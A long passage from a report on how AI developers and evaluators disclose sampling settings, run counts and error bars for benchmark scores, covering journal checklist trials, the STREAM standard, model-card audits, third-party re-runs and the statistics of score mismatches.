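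Some authors may not have known what temperature their model was set to. In the audit by Ko and colleagues, 55 of the 84 studies that reported how they accessed the model had used a public chat interface such as ChatGPT's website, which does not normally show users the setting. A journal should accept "we used the website, which does not show the temperature" as an answer, because readers can then see that the authors did not control the setting.

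Reporting did not clearly improve after TRIPOD-LLM became available. Suh and colleagues compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when the guideline first appeared online. The share of studies reporting the number of attempts fell from 27.4% to 18.0%, while the share reporting temperature or similar settings rose from 13.7% to 19.4%. Both changes could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also a weak test of the guideline because the later group covers only about five months. Many papers in that group would have been submitted before the guideline appeared, and *Nature Medicine* did not formally publish it until January 2025. An audit of articles from 2026 would be much more informative.

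### Two tests of checklists

The strongest evidence on whether checklists improve papers is IICARus, the PLOS ONE trial by Hair and colleagues. It concerned the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal experiments, which many authors ignore even though many journals endorse them.

Hair and colleagues randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts, submitted between March and June 2015, to two groups. In one group, the journal emailed authors that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with page numbers, before review. The other group went through the normal process. The authors, editors and reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

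The journal required a checklist, but if none arrived, staff sent one reminder and then let the paper proceed even without one. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors scored each one without knowing its group. No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions rose from 52.1% to 74.1%, the only statistically significant improvement on any part. The checklist group's papers spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the control group.

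The request may have had other effects, because the trial was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single part but could have missed smaller gains. With the checklist, 41.5% of papers said whether the researchers had assigned animals to groups at random, compared with 29.1% without it. Hair and colleagues had not planned that comparison and did not test it for significance, so it is only weak evidence of an effect.

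The second study found a much larger change. In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring life-science authors to submit a checklist when they revised their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), from the NPQIP project, compared 219 articles from before the requirement with 224 from after it. The researchers also scored 436 articles on similar subjects from other journals to check whether reporting was improving everywhere.

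Their main measure was whether papers on animal experiments covered four points: random assignment, blinding (whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment), sample size and exclusions. The number of Nature papers covering all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16.4%. In the other journals it went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189. The individual points improved far more:

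| Point covered in the paper | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| Sample-size calculation | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 12% |

Researchers could comply by admitting that they had not taken a precaution, and most of the gains came from such admissions. After the change, 63% of papers mentioned blinding, but only 23% reported using it. The checklist improved honesty about methods more than the methods themselves, but that honesty is still worth having and is roughly what a sampling disclosure is meant to achieve.

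The results were weaker on the points closest to sampling. The share of animal studies stating how many times the researchers had repeated an experiment rose from 23% to 37%, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The share defining their error bars was already 88% and rose to 92%.

### Why the results differed

The two studies used different measures, but the gap remains when they are compared on the same one. Hair and colleagues also counted how many PLOS ONE papers covered the same four points as the Nature study. The share was 1.5% in the control group and 0.9% in the checklist group, so the request had no visible effect. At the Nature journals, the same measure rose to 16.4%.

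Editorial follow-up is a more plausible explanation. The Nature journals made the checklist mandatory, and their staff worked with authors to complete it. They asked for it during revision, when authors have a strong reason to cooperate because acceptance is close. PLOS ONE asked for a checklist at submission and did not look at the answers. Reviewing them for about 44,000 submissions a year would have required many more staff.

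Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hair and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final manuscripts. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, which scores papers with software, found that *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points over a few years around its 2013 push. *PNAS* published several reports calling for more rigour, but its score rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

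The case for follow-up is still not proven. The Nature study was not randomised, and something else may have changed at those journals at the same time, such as reviewers' attention to reporting. The comparison articles matched on subject, but they came from 198 journals, many of them less selective. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* partly addresses this by comparing *Nature* with *Cell*, a journal of similar standing, and also found better reporting after the checklist. Neither design can separate the effect of the form from the effect of editors' efforts to enforce it. A trial that randomly assigned some completed checklists to a staff check would settle the question.

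### Applying the results to language models

The living-conditions result is mildly encouraging for model evaluations. Authors already know the cage temperature, lighting and food, and can add them in a sentence. The model version, temperature setting and number of runs are similarly easy to report. A journal that merely requested them might see some improvement, though one item out of 38 is weak evidence for that.

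A requirement to state what an error bar covers would be harder to enforce. In the PLOS ONE trial, pairs of trained assessors agreed no better than chance on whether a paper had specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. An editor faces the same kind of question when deciding whether an evaluation's basic unit was the run or the question. Wielinga's annotators also disagreed more than usual about the NeurIPS item on error bars. A journal would do better to make authors choose from "repeated attempts", "choice of questions" and "both" than to have staff infer the answer from the text.

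Editors can also demand more of researchers testing a language model than of those who have finished an animal experiment. Researchers who didn't blind an animal experiment can usually only admit it, while those testing a model can often run the benchmark five more times during revision. But the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then, so editors should ask for the original outputs at submission.

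Neither biomedical study checked whether the papers' statements were true. The assessors read the papers but not the laboratory records, so they would have counted a false statement about random assignment as compliance. Selective reporting may be even harder to catch in model evaluations, because an extra run can cost very little and leave no record outside the author's own files. An editor who suspects it can ask for complete logs or billing records, which a conference reviewer rarely has time to do. Those records may still omit runs made from another account.

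Journal policies also apply only to the scores that authors submit to journals. AI companies usually announce their results in model cards on the day they release a model, and no outside editor can delay publication.

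## Writing and auditing the sampling details in a model card

AI companies write their own model cards and publish them on their own websites, without needing anyone's approval. Researchers led by Margaret Mitchell proposed the format in 2019. For the strongest models, the cards have grown into long safety reports, but companies still decide how much to say about sampling. Two audits found that they usually say little, but neither audit counted how often companies state the number of attempts behind a score.

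### How a card reaches the public

McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, note that many in-house teams and outside evaluators contribute to the tests, often under intense time pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The company assembles these contributions into one document.

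Model cards tend to appear at or near launch, so a reader who notices that a card omits the number of runs can usually complain only after the model is on sale. For example, Anthropic announced its latest top model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a long review of the card by 11 November.

Reviews like Mowshowitz's are the closest thing to peer review that many model cards get, but they aren't designed to find missing settings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he concentrates on what is new and important and tries to skip material that looks as expected. A reviewer who reads this way can easily overlook a missing token limit.

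The scores used to advertise a model may also appear outside its model card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models' professional work, coding and computer use, while its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is organised mainly around biological, cyber and self-improvement risks. A disclosure rule that covered only model cards could miss much of the advertising.

A company benefits from a high score in a launch post, so it may have made many attempts and reported the best. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is more convenient for the company, so it may have made too few attempts. A model with a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt will usually fail a single trial, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

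### What STREAM requires

Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though its sampling criteria would suit almost any benchmark. A grader gives each of the 28 criteria 1 point if the model card satisfies it, 0.5 if the card meets only a stated minimum, and 0 otherwise.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and tried to avoid vague questions that a company could answer with empty text. They also had five people grade two existing cards with a near-final draft, then clarified the wording in response to their feedback. The result is much more specific than the NeurIPS item on statistical significance:

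| Fact | Minimum, for half credit | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling strategy | A brief description, such as "best-of-n" | A highly detailed description |
| Settings | Not required | Sampling parameters, such as temperature |
| Resource ceilings | Not required | Limits such as maximum tokens or time |
| Summary statistics | The most suitable ones, such as the mean or maximum | A reason for the choice, and clearly labelled figures |
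| Uncertainty | A standard error, confidence interval or similar measure | Clearly labelled figures |
| Number of runs | Not required | The runs included in the statistics |
| Questions used | The number of questions | For a partial test, its original size and how the evaluators chose the questions |

The first three rows belong to a single criterion on elicitation, which also covers prompts, tools and the software around the model. A second criterion covers uncertainty and the number of runs. A third requires the card to identify the versions tested and state whether any was identical to the released model.

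The minimum leaves out a lot. Consider an invented card:

> We used a short standard prompt and pass@1, with no tools or other software around the model. It scored 47%, with a standard error of 5 points.

This would probably earn half credit for both elicitation and uncertainty. A reader would not know the temperature, the token limit or the number of runs. A low token limit might have cut off half the answers.

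Full credit fills most of these gaps. But STREAM requires the number of runs "included for the statistics reported", so a company could do eight runs, average the best five, and truthfully report five. STREAM also wrongly treats the n in best-of-n as implying the number of runs, so a company that reports best-of-n performance can omit that number. A best-of-5 score uses five answers to each question, but the company could have repeated the entire procedure three times and published the highest result.

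"Best-of-5" is also incomplete without the selection rule. One of STREAM's model answers describes drawing five responses to each question and keeping "the highest-scoring response". If the score comes from the test's own marking, this is the same as counting a question as correct when any attempt succeeds. Codex-S scored far higher by that method than when the model chose which answer to submit. Selecting with the answer key is reasonable in a test for dangerous capabilities that aims to find the most a model can do, but it would be misleading in a launch post.

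The same difference in purpose affects the choice of summary statistic. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum to be the most useful in danger tests, because even one dangerous answer can matter. They want the company to briefly justify its choice. Reporting the number of runs matters even more for a maximum than for a mean, because the expected maximum rises with every extra run.

STREAM does not require a company to state which source of variation its error bars cover, and its example answers show why it should. They describe an invented model with a mean score of 47.3%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. If the standard deviation is between runs, two standard errors over ten runs are 8.2 × 2/√10, or about 5.2 points, which is the distance from the mean to each end of the interval. The interval therefore seems to cover variation between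 runs but not variation from the choice of questions.

One model answer does give the number of runs as ten. Another gives the same mean and interval for five runs, but the interval for five runs would have to extend at least 7 points on either side of the mean. These are illustrations rather than real results, but the mistake shows how easily a well-informed author can get such details wrong. Reporting both the standard deviation and the number of runs lets a reader check the interval.

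Finally, under STREAM, a company gets credit only for what is in the card itself, not for facts in a benchmark's original paper or on another web page. This is strict, but it saves readers from having to work out how a score was produced from several documents, any of which might change.

### Standard errors or confidence intervals

McCaslin and colleagues accept either a standard error or a confidence interval, but others disagree about which one companies should use. Miller recommends printing the standard error beside each score. It is compact, and readers can multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* takes the opposite view because many readers assume an error bar shows the range where the true value probably lies.

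Suppose two models have independent scores with the same standard error, s. If their error bars extend one standard error each way, the bars stop overlapping when the scores are 2s apart. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √2 × s, so a gap of 2s is only about 1.4 times that. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, so separate bars don't prove a real difference.

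Bars showing 95% intervals, by contrast, overlap until the scores are 3.9s apart, even though a gap of 2.8s is already significant at the usual 5% level. A reader who takes overlap as proof that two models are equal will miss real differences.

Confidence intervals are the better choice for a chart of individual scores, because readers who misread them become too cautious rather than falsely claiming that one model beats another. Labelling the bars clearly matters more than which kind is used, because a reader can convert one kind into the other only if the bars are labelled.

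### What readers can reconstruct from recent cards

Google sometimes puts sampling details outside the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports results from August and links to a separate page for its methods. Under STREAM's rule, nothing on that page would earn credit, though a reader who follows the link may find everything they need.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* is an example of how Google describes its methods. Unless otherwise noted, all Gemini scores are pass@1 and all results use the default sampling settings. For smaller benchmarks, Google averages over "multiple trials" to reduce variance.

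This is useful because readers then know that a score with no further note is not the best of several attempts. But the general statement doesn't specify the temperature or how many attempts "multiple" means. On a test of 30 questions with the spread of difficulty in Miller's example, variation between attempts alone gives the average a standard error of 5.3 points if "multiple" means two and 1.9 points if it means 16.

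The rival models' scores come mostly from their developers' own reports. A Gemini score can therefore appear beside one produced under quite different rules, and any details the rival's developer didn't disclose are also missing from Google's table.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* discloses that Google computed the model's result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as pass@1, while the other results from MathArena, an outside testing site, were best-of-32. This note omits the rule for choosing among the 32 answers, but readers who see it at least know not to compare the scores directly.

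Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it corrected the effort level reported for the model's best performance on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business, from "max effort" to "high effort".

The corrected statement gives the setting that produced the best result and implies that Anthropic tried more than one. To judge whether "high" really beat "max", the reader would also need the number of runs at each setting. If the two were equally good and Anthropic ran each once, either could have scored higher by chance.

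An outsider would have found the error hard to catch, because the disclosure "max effort" was complete but false. Anthropic had the records and could check. Its change log is good practice, since readers who had relied on the first version could see exactly what had changed.

OpenAI also keeps a change log. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and six days later expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

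When a test finds no failures, readers need to know the number of attempts to calculate how high the true failure rate could be. If a model never fails in 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the upper limit is 0.3%. This calculation applies only to situations like those in the test, which is the limitation OpenAI added.

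### The STREAM comparison of three cards

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) carried out the October 2025 audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They graded OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. They chose cards that were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or too little about ChemBio tests to grade.

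For most tests, two of the three authors independently compared the card with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Time was short for the Gemini card, so only one author graded it at first. All three then met to discuss every judgement and settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

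Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one card for at least one test, and eight were met fully. The cards met fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a laboratory-protocol test and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for a single test was 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

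None of the three cards fully described its elicitation. That criterion was one of seven that no card met, and every criterion with even partial credit was among the other 16, so all three cards seem to have missed the minimum for partial credit too. This is a poor result for elicitation as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about sampling, because the minimum covers prompts, sampling strategy, tools and surrounding software together. A card that gave the number of attempts but omitted its prompts would still get zero.

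Reed and colleagues found that all three cards reported results from versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google's card did worst overall, but it was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for this test. It omitted the human experts' scores, which the other two included, so each company could have improved its card by adding what a rival had reported.

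The virology test also shows that a score can mislead even when the method is stated. The o3 card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1, and stated that each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio, the test's developer, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct option. Under that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this advice because it had not yet been published. But a reader of the card would have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1, when the easier format may have been unable to show the difference.

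#### How far to trust the grades

All three graders helped write STREAM. They know what each criterion means, but they may have filled in gaps in its wording from memory, so their grades do not show whether outsiders would grade the same way. Their paper explains how they resolved disagreements but does not give a rate of agreement, which companies should report under STREAM when people grade a test. They acknowledge that reasonable observers could grade some items differently.

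They also have an obvious interest in showing that cards need their standard. This bias is less worrying because the companies had a chance to object, and because the graders published their reasons for each grade, so anyone can check them against the card and disagree. Bias hardly matters for a finding as plain as a missing confidence interval.

The age of the cards is a bigger limitation. They are from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Companies also replace their models quickly now. Anthropic published cards for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, then launched Fable 5.2 in November. The o3 card was about six months old when the comparison came out. At the current pace, a company would have already replaced its model, perhaps twice, by the time an audit that slow was published.

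### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues used software to examine far more results than anyone could grade by hand. By June 2026 their collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models, contributed by 30 organisations. As mentioned earlier, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in that collection lacked at least one basic field.

For ordinary tests, the basic fields are temperature and the maximum number of tokens. The token maximum was missing from 95.6% of combinations, slightly more often than temperature. For tests of models acting as agents, the software also checked for the evaluation's plan and limits, both of which were missing every time.

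These fields don't include the number of attempts or the number of runs. A record that lists a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 64,000 tokens could pass the check even if the score was the best of 20 runs. The audit therefore measures whether someone could set up the test again, not whether a reader knows how the company arrived at its score.

In one record in the paper, Writer, an AI company testing another developer's model, reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.8434343434343434 on GPQA-Diamond. The record's settings section is empty. The score is exactly 167/198, so it looks like the result of a single run through the 198 questions. An average over ten runs would usually not equal a whole number of correct answers out of 198. Readers should not have to infer the number of runs from the score.

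When sources report different scores for the same model, a reader can't tell which to believe without the sampling settings. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the collection has scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 14-point gap on a test that long, so the organisations probably used different procedures.

In 94 of the collection's 181 groups of scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. This count is harder to interpret because the threshold ignores random variation. If the threshold means five percentage points, two honestly reported single runs on a 198-question test, with the spread of difficulty in Miller's example, would differ by more than that about 22% of the time.

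#### Developers and third parties

Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases where both the developer and a third party had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers' contained 0.0%. The researchers conclude that the disclosure gap is worse when companies report their own results.

Because the figure is exactly zero, it probably reflects how the data were collected as well as what companies disclosed. Some records came from converters for common testing software, which can copy the settings automatically. Others came from leaderboards or volunteers. Settings that a company published can be lost when someone copies only the score.

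Google's wording for Gemini 3 Deep Think, "default sampling settings", shows how this could happen. The phrase is useful, but it doesn't give the temperature. A database with a field for temperature has no obvious place to put it, so the record would show a missing value.

Matching errors may add to the problem. The software has to match different names for the same model or test. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names by hand, it had matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Some of the 180 pairs may therefore compare different tests, which could explain some of the large disagreements between sources, perhaps including the one for GPT-5.

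Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is not complete, but argue that the gaps would persist on any platform that used the same sources. They are probably right, but those sources are not the model cards themselves. The audit shows convincingly that people who compare models through public databases rarely see the settings, though companies may still have published them.

Reed and colleagues read the documents closely, but they covered only three cards and gave one grade for several facts. Reuel and colleagues covered thousands of models but relied on whatever had reached the database. Within weeks, a small team could do a more useful audit by taking a few dozen recent cards, following their links, and counting separately how many state the number of attempts, the selection rule, the number of runs and what the error bars cover.

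### Withholding details for security

Companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything about a danger test. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone do the same. Reed and colleagues suggest that cards describe elicitation so thinly partly for this reason and partly because the details may be commercially valuable.

STREAM's third-party attestation option lets a company leave sensitive details out of the card if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the card. A grader then treats the withheld details as reported. Reed and colleagues applied this rule in their comparison, and all three cards still fell short on elicitation.

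This arrangement makes sense for methods of defeating safeguards, but it should rarely be necessary for basic sampling facts. Knowing that a company used a temperature of 1.0 and averaged five runs would hardly help an attacker, and a determined attacker would try more than once anyway. Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason to withhold some of these facts. A company might not want rivals to know how its product chooses among many draft answers, or how much computing it uses on each draft. It could still disclose that the system selects among drafts and never has access to the answer key.

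The wording of an attestation matters too. "The company's elicitation followed best practice" may reassure readers but does not help them interpret a score. An invented example of a better statement would be:

> We reviewed the full procedure and the logs the company gave us. The score is the mean of five runs, with one attempt per question. The logs contain no other complete runs.

This reveals nothing about how to misuse the model, and it covers the discarded runs that STREAM otherwise ignores.

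Attestation is also the only part of STREAM in which an outsider sees more than the card's readers do. If the logs were complete, it could be used to check accuracy as well as to protect secrets. But McCaslin and colleagues currently propose it only for facts that a company withholds, so a company could publish a false number of runs without needing any attestation.

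## Re-running the test: third-party evaluators

A third-party evaluator can run the test itself instead of relying on the developer's account. It gets access to the model, usually by paying for the same interface that customers use. It fixes the questions, the prompt, the temperature, the token limit and the number of attempts. Then it runs the test several times, publishes the settings and preferably the outputs, and compares its average with the developer's figure.

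This gives readers a second score whose sampling procedure they know, even though a match cannot confirm the developer's own disclosure.

Even finding the developer's figure can be difficult, because companies revise their announcements. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026. One score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, went from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post.

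OpenAI replied that it always verifies scores before publication and that such adjustments are normal. It also pointed out that the test's creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, had independently measured 99.9%, though only with a particular setup. The independent figure is the better defence, since nobody outside OpenAI can see its verification. An evaluator should still save a dated copy of the page it is comparing its results with.

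### How evaluators run their tests

Epoch AI uses each model's default API temperature and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question). It runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5, a mathematics test. Its charts show one standard error on each side of the average.

Readers can work out roughly what those error bars cover. Epoch AI reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on GPQA-Diamond, plus or minus 3 points. With 16 runs of 198 questions, random variation between attempts could contribute a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so the bar must also cover the choice of questions. Epoch AI calls this range a confidence interval, which could mislead readers who expect the usual 95%.

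Epoch AI also publishes transcripts for most of the tests it runs, showing every answer, its grade and the number of tokens. Readers can use them to recalculate the score, which most developers do not allow. Visitors must pass a CAPTCHA to see the transcripts, to keep web crawlers from collecting the questions for a future model's training data.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a different approach. This company ranks models by an index that combines nine tests, and it varies the number of attempts with the test:

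| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, factual knowledge | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| HLE-Diamond, difficult questions | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work in a computer terminal | 66 | 3 | 4.6 points |
| CritPt v2 hard subset, research problems | 40 | 5 | 5.4 points |

The last column is this report's calculation, not the company's. It applies the earlier variance formula to a right-or-wrong score, assumes the spread of difficulty in Miller's example, and accounts for variation across both attempts and questions. Running the large tests only once is a sensible way to save resources. On the small ones, a few extra attempts cannot make up for having so few tasks, and a lead of three or four points is little evidence that one model is better than another.

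Artificial Analysis sets the temperature at 0 or 0.6, whereas Epoch AI keeps the default. Default settings are closer to what a customer gets, but developers choose different defaults, and fixing the temperature removes that difference between models. The two organisations could therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same questions without either making a mistake.

A good protocol also has rules for failures. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, Artificial Analysis always divides by 500 attempts and counts errors and missing attempts as zero. The company therefore can't leave failed attempts out of the score, though a model can lose marks when its provider's servers fail. Artificial Analysis also warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those of Surge AI, which created the test, because it feeds in the documents differently and uses a different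 model as the judge.

The UK AI Security Institute supplies tools and methods to others. Epoch AI runs its tests on Inspect, the UK government's free software, which collects the settings and displays them with the logs. In July 2026 the institute and its US counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which charts how often Kimi K3 and other models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with 95% confidence intervals rather than standard errors.

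Tests of agents also need rules for the software around the model and the isolated computer it works on. For these, the international network of AI institutes refers evaluators to an example protocol from METR, a research organisation that specialises in testing agents.

### What the guidance for evaluators covers

The American guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), is voluntary. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

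NIST's draft distinguishes variation due to a model's random outputs from variation due to the choice of questions. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. But it presents the number of attempts per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Princeton researchers objected to that in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how much each task's results vary from run to run.

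They argue that an average doesn't show how a model fails. Suppose two agents both average 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks, and the other has a 0.7 chance of solving each task. Over five runs, the first agent will solve 70 of the tasks all five times, while the second will do so for only about 17. A company could give the 30 tasks the first agent fails to a person, but it could not predict which tasks the second would fail.

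The researchers support this with a study of 14 models, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary.

Five runs are enough to tell the two agents above apart, but not to certify a model on a particular task. At the 95% confidence level, a model that succeeds in all five runs could still have a true success rate as low as 55%. NIST could reasonably require several runs and publication of the results for each task, while leaving the exact number of runs to the evaluator.

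The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives firmer advice in its best-practice document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced on 23 July. The network advises evaluators to run several trials per question and record how many. It also advises them to document and justify the temperature, report the reasoning effort, name the provider, and state whether the score is a mean, a majority vote or pass@k. This covers most of a full sampling disclosure. The main omission is what the error bar covers, since the network asks only for "appropriate uncertainty quantification".

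The document also deals with a problem that checklists for authors mostly ignore, which is that evaluators adjust their own procedures. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on the whole test and reports the best one has inflated the score, even with honest intentions. Drawing on the UK institute's methods, the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for looking at how the model behaves
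- 70–80% of the questions for trying out prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator leaves alone until the tuning is over

On a small test, reporting only on held-out questions makes the score less precise. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 questions. Using Miller's spread again, the standard error would be about 4 points on 50 questions and 2 points on all 198, even with unlimited attempts at each question. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a fixed procedure and nothing to tune can use every question.

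It also recommends that evaluators detect badly configured models by checking whether results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's score, and investigating large discrepancies. But that set may contain only five questions. A model with a true score of 70% will get at least two of the five right 97% of the time, so a lower result suggests that the model is badly configured, but five questions are too few to reveal an inflated score.

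Evaluators also take a risk if they look for mistakes only when their results disagree with the developer's. If they keep correcting the setup until the two figures match, their measurement is no longer independent. Preregistration would help, and the network's version includes drafting the report before starting work on the model.

The Canadian contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is from ISED, the government's innovation department. It asks evaluators to give the model version, the temperature and any relationship with the developer, and calls for confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. For a score of 83 out of 100, it gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% and explains that the interval concerns performance on similar questions. It is clearer about error bars than the network's document, but it does not explicitly ask for the number of attempts, and an evaluator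 who kept the best of five attempts could satisfy its minimum list.

### When a mismatch is evidence

Suppose a developer reports 70% on a test of 200 questions, an outside evaluator gets 64%, and each ran the test once. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Two runs of an identical procedure would differ by that much about 20% of the time, so this mismatch is weak evidence that anything is wrong. On 2,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the gap about 4 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

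That calculation assumes each side drew its own questions. Usually both use the same ones, so neither can have had an easier set, and only the luck of the attempts remains. If the developer did K₁ runs and the evaluator K₂, then

variance of the gap = A × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂) / N

where N is the number of questions and A, as before, is the average variance among repeated answers to one question. With chances of success spread evenly from one third to 1, as in the earlier true-or-false example, A is about 0.185. For 200 questions this gives:

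| Questions | Developer's runs | Evaluator's runs | Standard error of the gap | Size of a 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 1 | 4.7 points | 1.3 standard errors |
| Same | 1 | 1 | 4.3 points | 1.4 standard errors |
| Same | 1 | 10 | 3.2 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| Same | 10 | 10 | 1.4 points | 4.4 standard errors |

Using the same questions makes little difference with one run each, because most of the variation in this example is between attempts at the same question. With ten runs each, the same 6-point gap becomes strong evidence.

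If the developer ran the test only once, the standard error of the gap between their scores never falls below 3.0 points, however many times the evaluator runs it. So to interpret a mismatch, a reader needs to know how many runs the developer did, and re-running the test does not reveal that.

Question-by-question results help even when both sides ran the test only once. In the example, the developer's run had 140 right answers and the evaluator's had 128. Suppose 24 questions were right only in the developer's run and 12 only in the evaluator's. If the procedures were identical, each of these 36 questions was equally likely to be right in either run, so the developer's lead of 12 has a standard error of √36, or 6 questions, and is two standard errors. If the runs had disagreed on 100 questions, split 56 to 44, the same lead would be only 1.2 standard errors.

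This arithmetic qualifies the reassuring GPQA-Diamond result mentioned earlier. Epoch AI treated its own average as the true score and its own standard error as the expected spread, then tested whether each developer's figure differed significantly. It found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. But with a standard error of 3 points, such a test detects only gaps of about 6 points or more, so it would usually miss a developer who published the best of five runs.

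The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was larger. Anthropic had reported 65%, ten points above Epoch AI's average. Even if Anthropic ran the test only once, the gap is about three standard errors on the same questions, so it is unlikely to be luck. Epoch AI blames differences in settings, but says it is hard to identify which ones because published scores often come without the prompt and temperature used.

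### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known mismatch concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2%, The Decoder reported. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI had scored earlier models such as GPT-4 below 2%.

OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Epoch AI's results, which Crouse (2025) dates to 18 April in *OpenAI’s o3*, gave the model a score of around 10%.

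The gap of about 15 points is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. If each ran the test once, the standard error of the gap is 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors.

BusinessGhana quotes three possible explanations from Epoch AI. OpenAI might have used more powerful software around the model, it might have allowed more computation per problem, or the different set of problems might have affected the score. The third is unlikely to explain the gap on its own. If the later set of 290 problems included all 180 of the earlier ones, a 25% score on those 180 would be 45 correct answers, or 15.5% of the later set even if the model solved none of the added problems.

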